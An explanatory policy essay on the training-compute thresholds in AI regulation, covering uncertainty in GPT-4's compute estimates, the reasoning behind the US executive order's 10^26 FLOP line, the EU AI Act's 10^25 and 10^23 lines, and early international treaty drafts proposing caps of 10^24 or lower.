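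Cottier and colleagues treat chip-hours as accurate to within a factor of 3 in their study of training costs. Applying that factor to GPT-4 gives a narrower range of 7 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A TIME chart of Epoch's data gives a factor of 5 for undisclosed models such as GPT-4, which would widen the range to between 4.2 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP.

I think the factor of 3 is the most useful of these because it allows for errors in the leaked inputs that SemiAnalysis reported. If those inputs are right, the estimate ranges only from about 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the maximum is 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would require the chips to run at full speed for 100 days.

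A threefold error in the estimate of GPT-4's compute matters little for some purposes, such as forecasting. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) uses GPT-4 as its baseline and projects that training runs could reach 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s. It reports that the compute of the largest models doubles about every seven months, so a baseline that is wrong by a factor of 3 moves a forecast by about 11 months. The error matters more for a legal limit, because it can change whether a model is above or below the limit.

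### The thresholds as multiples of GPT-4

The table compares six thresholds from the laws and proposals with GPT-4's training compute, using Epoch's central estimate and both ends of the factor-of-3 range. A value below 1 means GPT-4 exceeded the threshold. The last column uses the central estimates for all three OpenAI models.

| Threshold (FLOP) | If GPT-4 took 7 × 10^24 | If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 | If GPT-4 took 6.3 × 10^25 | OpenAI models below the threshold |
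| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 | 0.014 | 0.0048 | 0.0016 | none of the three |
| 10^24 | 0.14 | 0.048 | 0.016 | GPT-3 |
| 10^25 | 1.4 | 0.48 | 0.16 | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.40 | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| 10^26 | 14 | 4.8 | 1.6 | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| 10^27 | 143 | 48 | 16 | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |

Of the thresholds, only 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^25 fall within this range. Cottier and colleagues model most of their inputs with log-normal distributions, in which errors multiply. If GPT-4's true compute follows such a distribution, with a 90% range extending a factor of 3 either side of 2.1 × 10^25, there is a 13% chance that it was below 10^25, the European reporting threshold, a 40% chance that it exceeded 2.5 × 10^25, and a 1% chance that it exceeded 10^26. A limit of 2.5 × 10^25 is therefore an unreliable test of whether a model took more compute than GPT-4.

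With TIME's factor of 5, the top of the range is just over 10^26 FLOP, so GPT-4 could have crossed the American threshold too. With the factor of 31, GPT-4 could have used less than 10^24 FLOP, or come within a factor of 1.5 of 10^27. GPT-4 is above 10^23 on all of these estimates.

The comparison with GPT-3.5 in the last column is less certain than it looks. GPT-3.5, the first ChatGPT model, is over a limit of 10^24 FLOP at an estimated 2.6 × 10^24, but it would be under the limit if that estimate is too high by a factor of 3.

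These figures cover only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2, once experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning are included. Under a rule that counted all of this compute, GPT-4's total would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the median multiplier and 2.5 × 10^25 at the lowest.

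## Why did the 2023 US executive order set its line at 10^26?

White House officials apparently wanted a line that no existing AI model had crossed but the next generation would cross. One of them gave this account at a briefing before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The account reached the public second-hand, and the order gives no reason for the figure.

### What section 4.2 required

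The figure appears in section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023). Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president influence industry for national security, and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups. Companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or had shown that they intended to, had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how the weights were protected. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Anyone who acquired or owned a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its location and total computing power.

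Three numbers determined who had to report:

- more than 10^26 operations to train any model
- more than 10^23 operations to train a model primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences
- a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster in a single data centre, with its machines linked at over 100 gigabits per second

The order counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, and its definitions do not distinguish between number formats. They also cover any "assignment" of a number, which is broader than the usual count of additions and multiplications.

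The order's threshold for computing clusters is a speed of 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips to reach. The 25,000 A100s that SemiAnalysis described for GPT-4 would have reached about one-thirteenth of it. A cluster exactly at the threshold could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed, or in 29 days at 40% of full speed.

The order gives no reason for its cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second, which fits the 10^26 model threshold only loosely. A developer running 10,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed would pass 10^26 operations in nine and a half months, so it would have to report the model but not the cluster. This matters more in section 4.2(c), which directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The interim test there required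 both a run above 10^26 operations and a cluster of 10^20 operations per second, so a foreign customer who rented those 10,000 chips would not have met it.

### A definition with a provisional number

The order defines a dual-use foundation model largely by what it can do. Such a model performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if safeguards are added before release.

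This wording, like "more powerful than GPT-4", is hard to apply before a model is trained, and the order required reports on planned training. The drafters therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. The three numbers applied only until those conditions were set. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS said at the time that experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough to qualify.

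Until Commerce wrote its conditions, the compute threshold could cover models that didn't meet the definition and miss models that did. For example, a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations was reportable, while one that could design weapons but took only 5 × 10^25 was not, at least under this threshold.

### What officials said

The best evidence for why the order used 10^26 comes from *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), which TIME published two days after the signing. Scharre, who had attended the briefing, told Henshall that an administration official said there that the threshold would miss current models but would probably catch the next generation of state-of-the-art ones. The official is anonymous, and the White House did not respond to TIME in time for publication. Still, the explanation came from inside the administration at the time, and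 Scharre follows compute thresholds professionally.

The remark fits the estimates then available. Henshall, citing Epoch AI, reported that GPT-4 was trained with a fifth of the threshold compute, and that training compute had been doubling every six months. At that rate, going from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 operations to 10^26 takes about 14 months. GPT-4's training ended in August 2022, so a company following the trend would have reached the threshold around the time Biden signed the order.

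The next generation took longer to appear. The Associated Press reported in September 2024 that no publicly available model had reached 10^26, though some companies had probably started to build one. If so, they already had to report to the government, because the requirement also covered planned training. In early 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still reported no known model above 10^26.

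The same AP article, as ABC News ran it, supports the official's account. It reported that the people who had crafted such rules acknowledged the thresholds were an imperfect starting point for separating the best existing systems from the next generation. But the AP did not name these people, and the article covered California's bill as well as Biden's order, so its report is weaker evidence about the order's 10^26 threshold than Scharre's recollection is.

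Outsiders interpreted the threshold the same way, without citing any official. The day after the signing, Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* described the rules as covering models "significantly more powerful than GPT-4". Heim and Koessler inferred in 2024 that the order targeted only models above the current frontier. They added that regulators should choose 10^26 only if they believe that no current model has worrying capabilities, even after fine-tuning and other improvements.

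That last belief is Heim and Koessler's condition for a sensible threshold. As Scharre relayed the remark, the official only placed the line relative to existing models and did not say that those models were safe or that danger began at 10^26. In effect, the drafters put a number on the boundary that the July 2023 voluntary commitments had described as the "current industry frontier". According to the AP, some lawmakers and safety advocates took the number to signal a level of computing power that might enable weapons of mass destruction, but the published evidence about the drafters doesn't support this reading.

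### An earlier 10^26

In July 2023, about three months before the order, Anderljung and colleagues had already used the 10^26 figure twice in an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on how governments might regulate the most capable models.

"Frontier AI Regulation" first suggested that a regulator could assume that any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, might have dangerous capabilities. It later noted that any definition would probably cover too many models, and suggested exempting those below "(say) 1E26 FLOP" so that small and academic developers would have no doubt about whether the rules applied to them. A footnote estimated that the compute for a training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more.

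A threshold used as a trigger needs different evidence from one used as an exemption, because a trigger that catches a harmless model wastes some effort, whereas an exemption is safe only if nothing below the line is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no broadly capable model so far appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which would justify exempting models up to the size of GPT-4, but not a model four times larger. They presented 10^26 only as an example and said they had no definite recommendation.

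The White House may have taken its number from this paper, but neither the order nor the official's reported remark mentions the paper. The match is weak evidence because 10^26 is also the next power of ten above GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25.

The order also left out two of the paper's ideas. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a formula could lower the threshold as new models did better on standard tests with the same compute, much as some American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation. Biden's order instead left all changes to the Commerce Department's judgment. Anderljung and colleagues also worried that a developer could stop just under the threshold and publish the model, and that someone else could then train it further. As a possible remedy, they suggested minimal requirements for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute.

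### The lower figure for biology

The order gives no reason for the 10^23 line either. The dangers listed in its definition begin with a group of weapons that includes biological ones, which suggests a safety motive. Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies also had to report any red-team results about biological weapons. Concern about these weapons could explain why the drafters wanted a separate line for biology, but not why they chose 10^23.

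The order's biological threshold, 10^23, is a tenth of what the drafters would have reached by scaling down the general threshold. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2, generally need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models, and dividing 10^26 by 100 gives 10^24. In April 2024, Heim noted that one known model appeared to exceed the biological threshold, while none exceeded the general one. The official's explanation for 10^26 therefore cannot also account for 10^23.

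The lower line also covers work that a university laboratory could pay for. At Heim and Koessler's price of roughly $70 million for 10^26 operations, 10^23 costs about $70,000. They were unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for biological tools, partly because so many developers could cross it. These tools also depend much more on the quality of their data, and there is little research on how their abilities grow with compute. Heim and Koessler thought a threshold might suit language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3, but there is little research on those either.

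### A duty to report

For models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the order only required companies to report information. Heim and Koessler point out that companies had to report the results of any red-team tests and any security measures they had taken, but did not have to run tests or secure their models. Heim and Koessler expected the reporting requirement to push companies to do both, to avoid looking irresponsible.

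Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, told Henshall it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model was unsafe. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to block the model's release or even order its deletion. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, thought that using the Defense Production Act to force disclosure was already "very aggressive" and that the government would be on weaker legal ground if it acted against an unsafe model. If Blanchard was right, Biden could hardly have used the act to cap compute.

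This limited purpose makes a high number easier to defend. If the line was somewhat too high, the government would learn about a new generation of models a little late, and companies with existing models would have nothing to report. A cap at 10^26 would have allowed every model that existed at the time, plus one trained with nearly five times GPT-4's compute.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists warned in Henshall's article that companies might aim for similar performance with slightly less compute to stay below the threshold, particularly if the required reports threatened to expose trade secrets.

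### Wiener's defence in California

State Senator Scott Wiener used the same figure in Senate Bill 1047, which he introduced in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to evaluate their safety before release. It was stricter than Biden's order, but it did not ban models above a certain size or require a licence to train them.

An early version of the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that should perform similarly on common benchmarks, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Wiener later narrowed it to protect startups, limiting it to models that exceeded 10^26 operations and also cost at least $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that only further legislation could change the cost condition.

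The startup investor Y Combinator objected that a FLOP threshold might not capture the risks of future models, because the technology was still evolving. Wiener replied on 1 July 2024 in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He argued that the threshold spared developers from testing models that, on the evidence so far, could not cause "critical harm". Every publicly released model was below 10^26, and testers had checked those models for highly hazardous capabilities. He added that the White House used the same threshold, and that a new state body could change it after 2027.

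Wiener's argument supports a line somewhere above the models already tested, but not 10^26 in particular. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would have been exempt, even though it would have used about four times as much compute as GPT-4 and nobody had tested one that large. He relied on the order for the exact number.

The $100 million condition initially added little. It matches the cost in Anderljung and colleagues' footnote, though Wiener doesn't mention their paper in his letter. At Heim and Koessler's lower price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition would already have been stricter than the 10^26 threshold. As computing got cheaper, the condition would have exempted more models above 10^26.

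The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Its interview *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha* argues that better algorithms and cheaper computing would soon let much smaller runs match a 10^26 model, so the rule would spread to startups. That could have happened under the early version of the bill, which covered models of similar performance. The narrower version would not have covered a model that matched the leaders with compute below the line.

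Yacine Jernite, who leads policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, made the more telling criticism in the AP article. He said the FLOP metric had emerged in "good faith" before Biden's order but was becoming obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models. He also thought some widely used products could do harm without triggering California's proposed scrutiny. Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's nonprofit research division, went further and saw "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. Her criticism is stronger against people who treat 10^26 as the point where danger begins than against officials who wanted early notice of the next models.

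Ben Horowitz, a16z's co-founder, also complained that lawmakers expected a handful of big companies to jump through "flaming hoops". That complaint fits SB 1047 better than Biden's order, since the bill would have required a developer in California to evaluate its model before releasing it. His objection to limits on mathematics fits neither, because neither limited the size of a training run.

### After the order

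President Trump revoked Biden's order when he took office in January 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes that the AI Diffusion Framework, a US chip-export rule from the same month, also used 10^26. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened a group of experts on frontier models, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the 10^26 threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than that many operations, including fine-tuning. Trump's order of June 2026 relies on a classified threshold for cyber capabilities, according to Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable*.

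## Why did the EU AI Act set its line at 10^25?

A draft of the AI Act dated 28 November 2023 set the line at 10^26 FLOP, the American figure, but a new draft eight days later lowered it to 10^25. The European Commission has since said that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. In December 2023, GPT-4 was the only model that experts were confident exceeded it. The drafts and press reports of the time do not show who asked for the lower figure, or why.

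### What Article 51 does

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which covers the large language models behind chatbots. Every company that puts such a model on the EU market has to document it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Article 51 classifies some of these models as having "systemic risk", and their providers must also test them and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from early 2025, describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. For example, a model could make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop.

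A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Benchmarks can establish this, but the law also presumes it of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page. So the provider of a model above the threshold has to show that it poses no systemic risk, while the Commission has to make the case for including a model below it.

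A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. In *Recital 112* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lawmakers explain that they expected companies to know before training ends. The provider may argue in its notification that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the group.

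*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December 2023 deal, traces this rebuttal procedure to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. Microsoft and Apple used the equivalent provision in that law to contest the Commission's treatment of services such as Bing and iMessage. The analysis suggests that lawmakers allowed rebuttals because they knew so little about the systemic risks of very capable models.

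The Commission can also add a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, another law firm's copy of the Act, lists the criteria the Commission may consider, starting with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute. They also include capability test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be added if it had enough users in Europe.

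The Commission can change the number without a new law. Under Article 51, it must amend the thresholds by delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers in the main law, when this is necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could prompt a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes operations cheaper, so more companies cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the group above it is meant to stay small.

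### From 10^26 to 10^25 in eight days

The European Parliament's position of June 2023 had no compute threshold and put duties on the provider of every foundation model, the usual term then for a large model that others can build on. The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, had mainly wanted to regulate high-risk uses. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, the two sides seemed close to agreeing on stricter rules for only the most powerful models after a negotiating session on 24 October, and Parliament dropped its plan for uniform rules.

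Spain, which chaired the Council that autumn, then proposed special supervision for "high-impact" foundation models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The talks broke down on 10 November. Germany, France and Italy refused tighter regulation of foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that a technical meeting on 27 November also made no progress.

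The next day, the Spanish presidency sent the member states a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). A model would count as posing a systemic risk if it met either a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP or a threshold of 10,000 registered business users in the EU. In its covering note, the presidency described both thresholds but gave no reason for either number. The compute threshold matches the one in President Biden's order, signed four weeks earlier, which suggests a connection, but the presidency did not mention the order.

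The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a leaked text dated 6 December, has the lower figure. Its drafters changed more than the number:

| Provision | 28 November draft | 6 December draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute presumption | more than 10^26 FLOP | more than 10^25 FLOP, "cumulative" |
| 10,000 business users in the EU | automatic presumption | no separate presumption |
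| Duty to evaluate models | all general-purpose models | models with systemic risk only |
| Procedure for changing the thresholds | implementing acts | delegated acts |

The threshold may have dropped from 10^26 to 10^25 partly because the evaluation duty became narrower. The November draft required every provider to evaluate its models, so GPT-4 would have been tested even though no existing model crossed the 10^26 line. The December draft required evaluation only for models above the line. At 10^26, no model on the market would automatically have faced that duty, but at 10^25 GPT-4 did. The two changes would make sense as a bargain, but neither draft presents them as one.

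The lower figure also fits the law's definition of high-impact capabilities better. The November draft already defined these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. GPT-4 met that definition more or less by default, but its estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP was only a fifth of the draft's compute threshold. With the threshold at 10^25, GPT-4 meets both the definition and the compute presumption.

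Negotiators could have seen similar figures at the time. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo the nonprofit published just before the final talks, listed thresholds under debate from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. It counted no company models above 10^26, two between 10^25 and 10^26, and eight between 10^24 and 10^25. The two were from OpenAI and Inflection, and the Inflection entry was unconfirmed.

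The Future Society wanted stricter duties for models at 10^24 FLOP and above, arguing that companies could easily afford them. It estimated that building a model at 10^24 FLOP required an investment of about €61 million, and that complying with Parliament's much heavier June proposal would add 1.34%. At 10^25 FLOP, the investment was €234 million and compliance would add 0.42%. These are rough estimates from an organisation arguing for regulation, though it tried to err on the high side, for example by assuming San Francisco salaries.

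### Who asked for the lower figure?

Parliament is the most plausible source of the 10^25 threshold. It had wanted duties for all foundation models, and it got its way on another point in the same article. The Council presidency preferred implementing acts, which give the member states more say, but had warned them that it might have to concede delegated acts to Parliament, and the December draft has delegated acts. Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach to foundation models "seems to have prevailed" over pressure from France, Germany and Italy to rely on codes of conduct, but the report does not mention the compute threshold.

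The Commission could equally have supplied the number. It had circulated its own compromise in November, and the heading of the 6 December text refers to changes from a "Commission compromise proposal v2". Or the negotiators may have compromised between the presidency's 10^26 and The Future Society's 10^24, since 10^25 is a factor of ten from each. The leaked drafts don't show which explanation is correct.

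France and Germany worried about how the rules would affect their own developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. But they had little reason to resist the change on those companies' behalf, because The Future Society's list of companies with models above 10^24 included no European firm. Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary, did not mention compute when she said Mistral would probably escape the rules for now because it was still in its research and development phase (Deutsch, 2023, *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*).

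*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* connects the approach to *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues that gave 10^26 as an example. It also says that compute thresholds entered the EU debate late, and that it is unclear how the lower EU figure relates to that paper's idea of "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". This link may explain where lawmakers found the method, and perhaps the November figure, but not why they chose 10^25.

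### What the Commission said the line was for

Commission officials partly explained the choice at a press conference on the Monday after the deal. According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply*, they indicated that they had chosen the criterion to include important generative AI models. But they suggested that nobody had discussed whether existing models met it, and said the rules "were not written with certain companies in mind". Companies would have to assess their own models.

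The negotiators very likely considered existing models, given the memo from The Future Society and the experts who told Bloomberg that weekend that only GPT-4 automatically qualified. Officials may have wanted to avoid ruling publicly on a model whose compute OpenAI had not disclosed.

The European Commission explained the threshold more clearly in its questions and answers of early 2025, writing that it is meant to catch any model at least as capable as the strongest ones to date. The Commission may change the number so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". It did not name GPT-4 or any other model as the target, so the link to GPT-4 is a strong inference from the date and the estimates.

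The American official who explained the 10^26 line described nearly the opposite aim, a threshold above current models that the next generation would probably reach. The rules' purposes explain part of the difference. Biden's order asked for information about models still in training, so a line above every existing model gave the government early notice. The AI Act attaches duties to models that companies sell or release in Europe, so if the line had been above all of them, the strictest duties would have applied to no one.

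But the duties for general-purpose models did not begin until 2 August 2025, 20 months after the deal. By then, developers had trained many more models above 10^25. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) counted eight such models when the Act entered into force in August 2024.

### Proposals to move it in both directions

Two days after the deal, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, urged the Commission to lower the line to 10^24 by delegated act (*Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, 2023). That would have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's Bard, which he believed already showed systemic risks. He also recommended banning the open release of high-performing models at around 10^23 FLOP, because users who download a model can easily remove its safety features.

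Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) recommend raising the line to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They wrote the study, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the Commission's position.

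The case for raising the line rests mainly on the growth of training compute. According to the study, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest runs would have grown ten- to fifteenfold in the 20 months before the EU duties began, so raising the line tenfold would roughly restore its original distance from the most advanced models.

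Erben and colleagues also suggest keeping the line from falling behind again by pegging it to a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Had the EU done this in December 2023, with GPT-4 as the largest run, the line would have been 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, low enough to include GPT-3.5. The peg would reach the 10^26 that they recommend only once someone had trained a model with 10^27 FLOP. They also propose that the regulator review the line twice a year, considering how many models exceed it, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient algorithms have become.

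The line has to rise over time if the EU wants to examine whichever models are the most advanced, but it has to fall as algorithms improve if the EU wants to catch every model above a certain level of capability. Erben and colleagues leave this choice to policymakers, but the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities compares models with the most advanced ones, which favours raising the line. Hacker's case for 10^24 depends on a model's absolute danger, which does not fall when a rival trains a stronger one. The study allows that society may adapt to a given capability over time, for example by using other AI models for defence, but says the relationship between capability and systemic risk "remains poorly understood".

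Staffing is another reason for a higher threshold. Clark (2024) pointed out in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that governments would have to hire people able to interpret the test results of models above their thresholds. Lowering the threshold adds to that work. With a higher threshold, the Commission could still designate dangerous smaller models individually, but it would have to make the case for each one.

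Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their advice could quickly become outdated. They write that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier, and that much of their guidance draws on limited data and informal conversations with company employees. They also note that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training.

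### The lower line at 10^23

In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines with a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help companies work out whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than that and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider then has the basic duties on documentation and copyright, but has to assess systemic risks only if the model also falls under Article 51.

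The figure comes from a phrase about model size. Recital 98 of the Act describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general enough to qualify. The phrase was already in the draft of 6 December 2023. As Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations* explains, the Commission used this description as its benchmark for 10^23. With the formula C ≈ 6 · P · D, a model with exactly a billion parameters would need

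10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) = 1.7 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 17 trillion, which is more text than SemiAnalysis reported for GPT-4. A model with five billion parameters would need only 3.3 trillion. The threshold is therefore well above what a billion-parameter model would take on a modest data set.

The Commission calls the 10^23 criterion indicative, so it does not settle on its own whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a model below 10^23 can still qualify if it is general enough, and a model above it can fall outside the definition, for example if it only forecasts the weather. The 10^23 line thus concerns the breadth of a model's abilities, while the 10^25 line is a proxy for their strength. An international cap at 10^23 would forbid nearly every model that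 the EU's guidelines treat as general-purpose.

As of 27 July 2026, no amending law or delegated act had changed the 10^25 threshold. The official text on that date, which includes the amendments made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps the original figure in Article 51. In May 2026, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page still listed both the 10^23 and 10^25 thresholds, and described the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review".

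## Why did the first treaty drafts choose 10^24 or lower?

The EU's 10^25 threshold was low enough to put extra duties on GPT-4. The first people to draft an international ban wanted companies to stop training models of that size, so they set their limits lower. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in the autumn of 2023. A draft by the forecaster Tolga Bilge from the same year barred companies from training models above 10^23 FLOP and everyone from training models above 2.5 × 10^25. Miotti and Wasil's reasons support a cap well below GPT-4, but would justify 10^23 or 10^25 about as well.

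### What Miotti and Wasil proposed

Conjecture, the company where Miotti worked, gave no figures for its two thresholds in July 2023. Three months later, in *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) recommended that governments prohibit the development of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, which they described as "around the size of ChatGPT". They published the paper on 31 October, the day before the first global AI safety summit, and suggested that Britain or the United States begin with a national cap. Their draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, followed on 1 November, though its current version names only Miotti.

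Both texts appeared within two days of President Biden's order, but Miotti and Wasil do not cite the order in *Taking control*, so their lower figure was probably not a response to it.

The treaty's ban is broader than the one in *Taking control*. Miotti and Wasil would prohibit only the development of systems above the cap, and would exempt a single international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of intellectual tasks.) Under the treaty, states would also prohibit the "deployment, transfer, possession and use" of such systems, civilian or military, with no exemption for an international laboratory or for existing models. GPT-4, at about 20 times the cap, would have become illegal to use. So would GPT-3.5, the original ChatGPT model, if the estimate of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP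 is about right.

Miotti and Wasil gave no reason for setting the treaty's Danger Threshold at 10^21 FLOP, the level at which developers must begin to show safeguards such as outside audits and information security. The figure is very low. One H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would reach it in 29 days. Training a model with a billion parameters on 167 billion tokens would also reach it. At Heim and Koessler's price, that much computation would cost about $700. Even MIRI's *Summary* of its later agreement sets the monitoring threshold ten times higher.

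*Taking control* requires developers between the two thresholds to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", but Miotti and Wasil acknowledge that AI experts do not know how to provide it. If regulators applied that standard from 10^21, they would have to refuse nearly every run, so the ban would in effect start at a thousandth of the stated cap. The treaty's milder requirement avoids this problem.

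### The yearly review in Geneva

The states that joined the treaty would meet in Geneva to review the cap one year after the treaty took effect, and at least once a year after that. The drafters called both thresholds imperfect proxies. They expected dangerous systems to need less compute over time as developers found better algorithms and new ways of prompting models, so they expected to lower the thresholds.

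A yearly meeting may be too slow. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, compares it with Heim and Koessler's view that regulators may need to revise thresholds every couple of months. The delay matters less the further the cap is below the models it is meant to prevent. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then match the original GPT-4 after about four and a half years, but a run of 10^25 would match it after only one. The lower cap would leave several conferences in which to react. This is a good argument for 10^24 over 10^25, though Miotti and Wasil did not make it.

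The treaty has no formula for lowering the cap and no voting rule for the conference. A new international agency would adjust the thresholds, but states would promise only to negotiate in good faith to create it.

The agency could also lift the ban, but only with compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy both human-level AI and artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in most or all domains. This is a very demanding condition for a limit at ChatGPT's size, because evidence that models of 10^25 FLOP are harmless would not meet it. The agency could, however, use its separate power to adjust the threshold.

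It is less clear how the agency would gather its evidence. In *Taking control*, MAGIC could train models above the cap and study them. The treaty tasks the agency with researching highly powerful systems but does not exempt it from the ban. One reader who compared the texts thought an exemption would be a very bad idea, because the danger of losing control of an AI does not depend on who builds it. The reader argued that if the cap is low enough that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects, and that if the cap is any higher, exceeding it is not safe for MAGIC either.

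The first half of this objection is weaker than the second, because a cap may be deliberately cautious. Training somewhat above it may probably be safe for one careful laboratory but not for many competing companies. But that laboratory would then need its own limit, and Miotti and Wasil did not give MAGIC one.

### Do the reasons lead to 10^24?

Miotti and Wasil based the figure on four claims about AI development, the first of which concerned hardware. In a 1998 paper, the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict when machines would match the processing power of the human brain. Miotti and Wasil wrote that his estimates implied AGI would arrive in the 2020s, and that existing AI systems already used human-level amounts of computing power.

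But Moravec's comparison is about a machine's speed, whereas the cap limits the total operations in a training run. Converting one into the other requires choosing a length of time, which Miotti and Wasil did not do. A machine that does 10^16 operations per second, a figure some people use for the brain, takes a little over three years to reach 10^24. At 10^14 operations per second, it takes more than 300 years. If matching the brain's speed were the sign of danger, a limit in FLOP/s would make more sense, though it would be extremely strict, since about ten H100s reach 10^16 FLOP/s.

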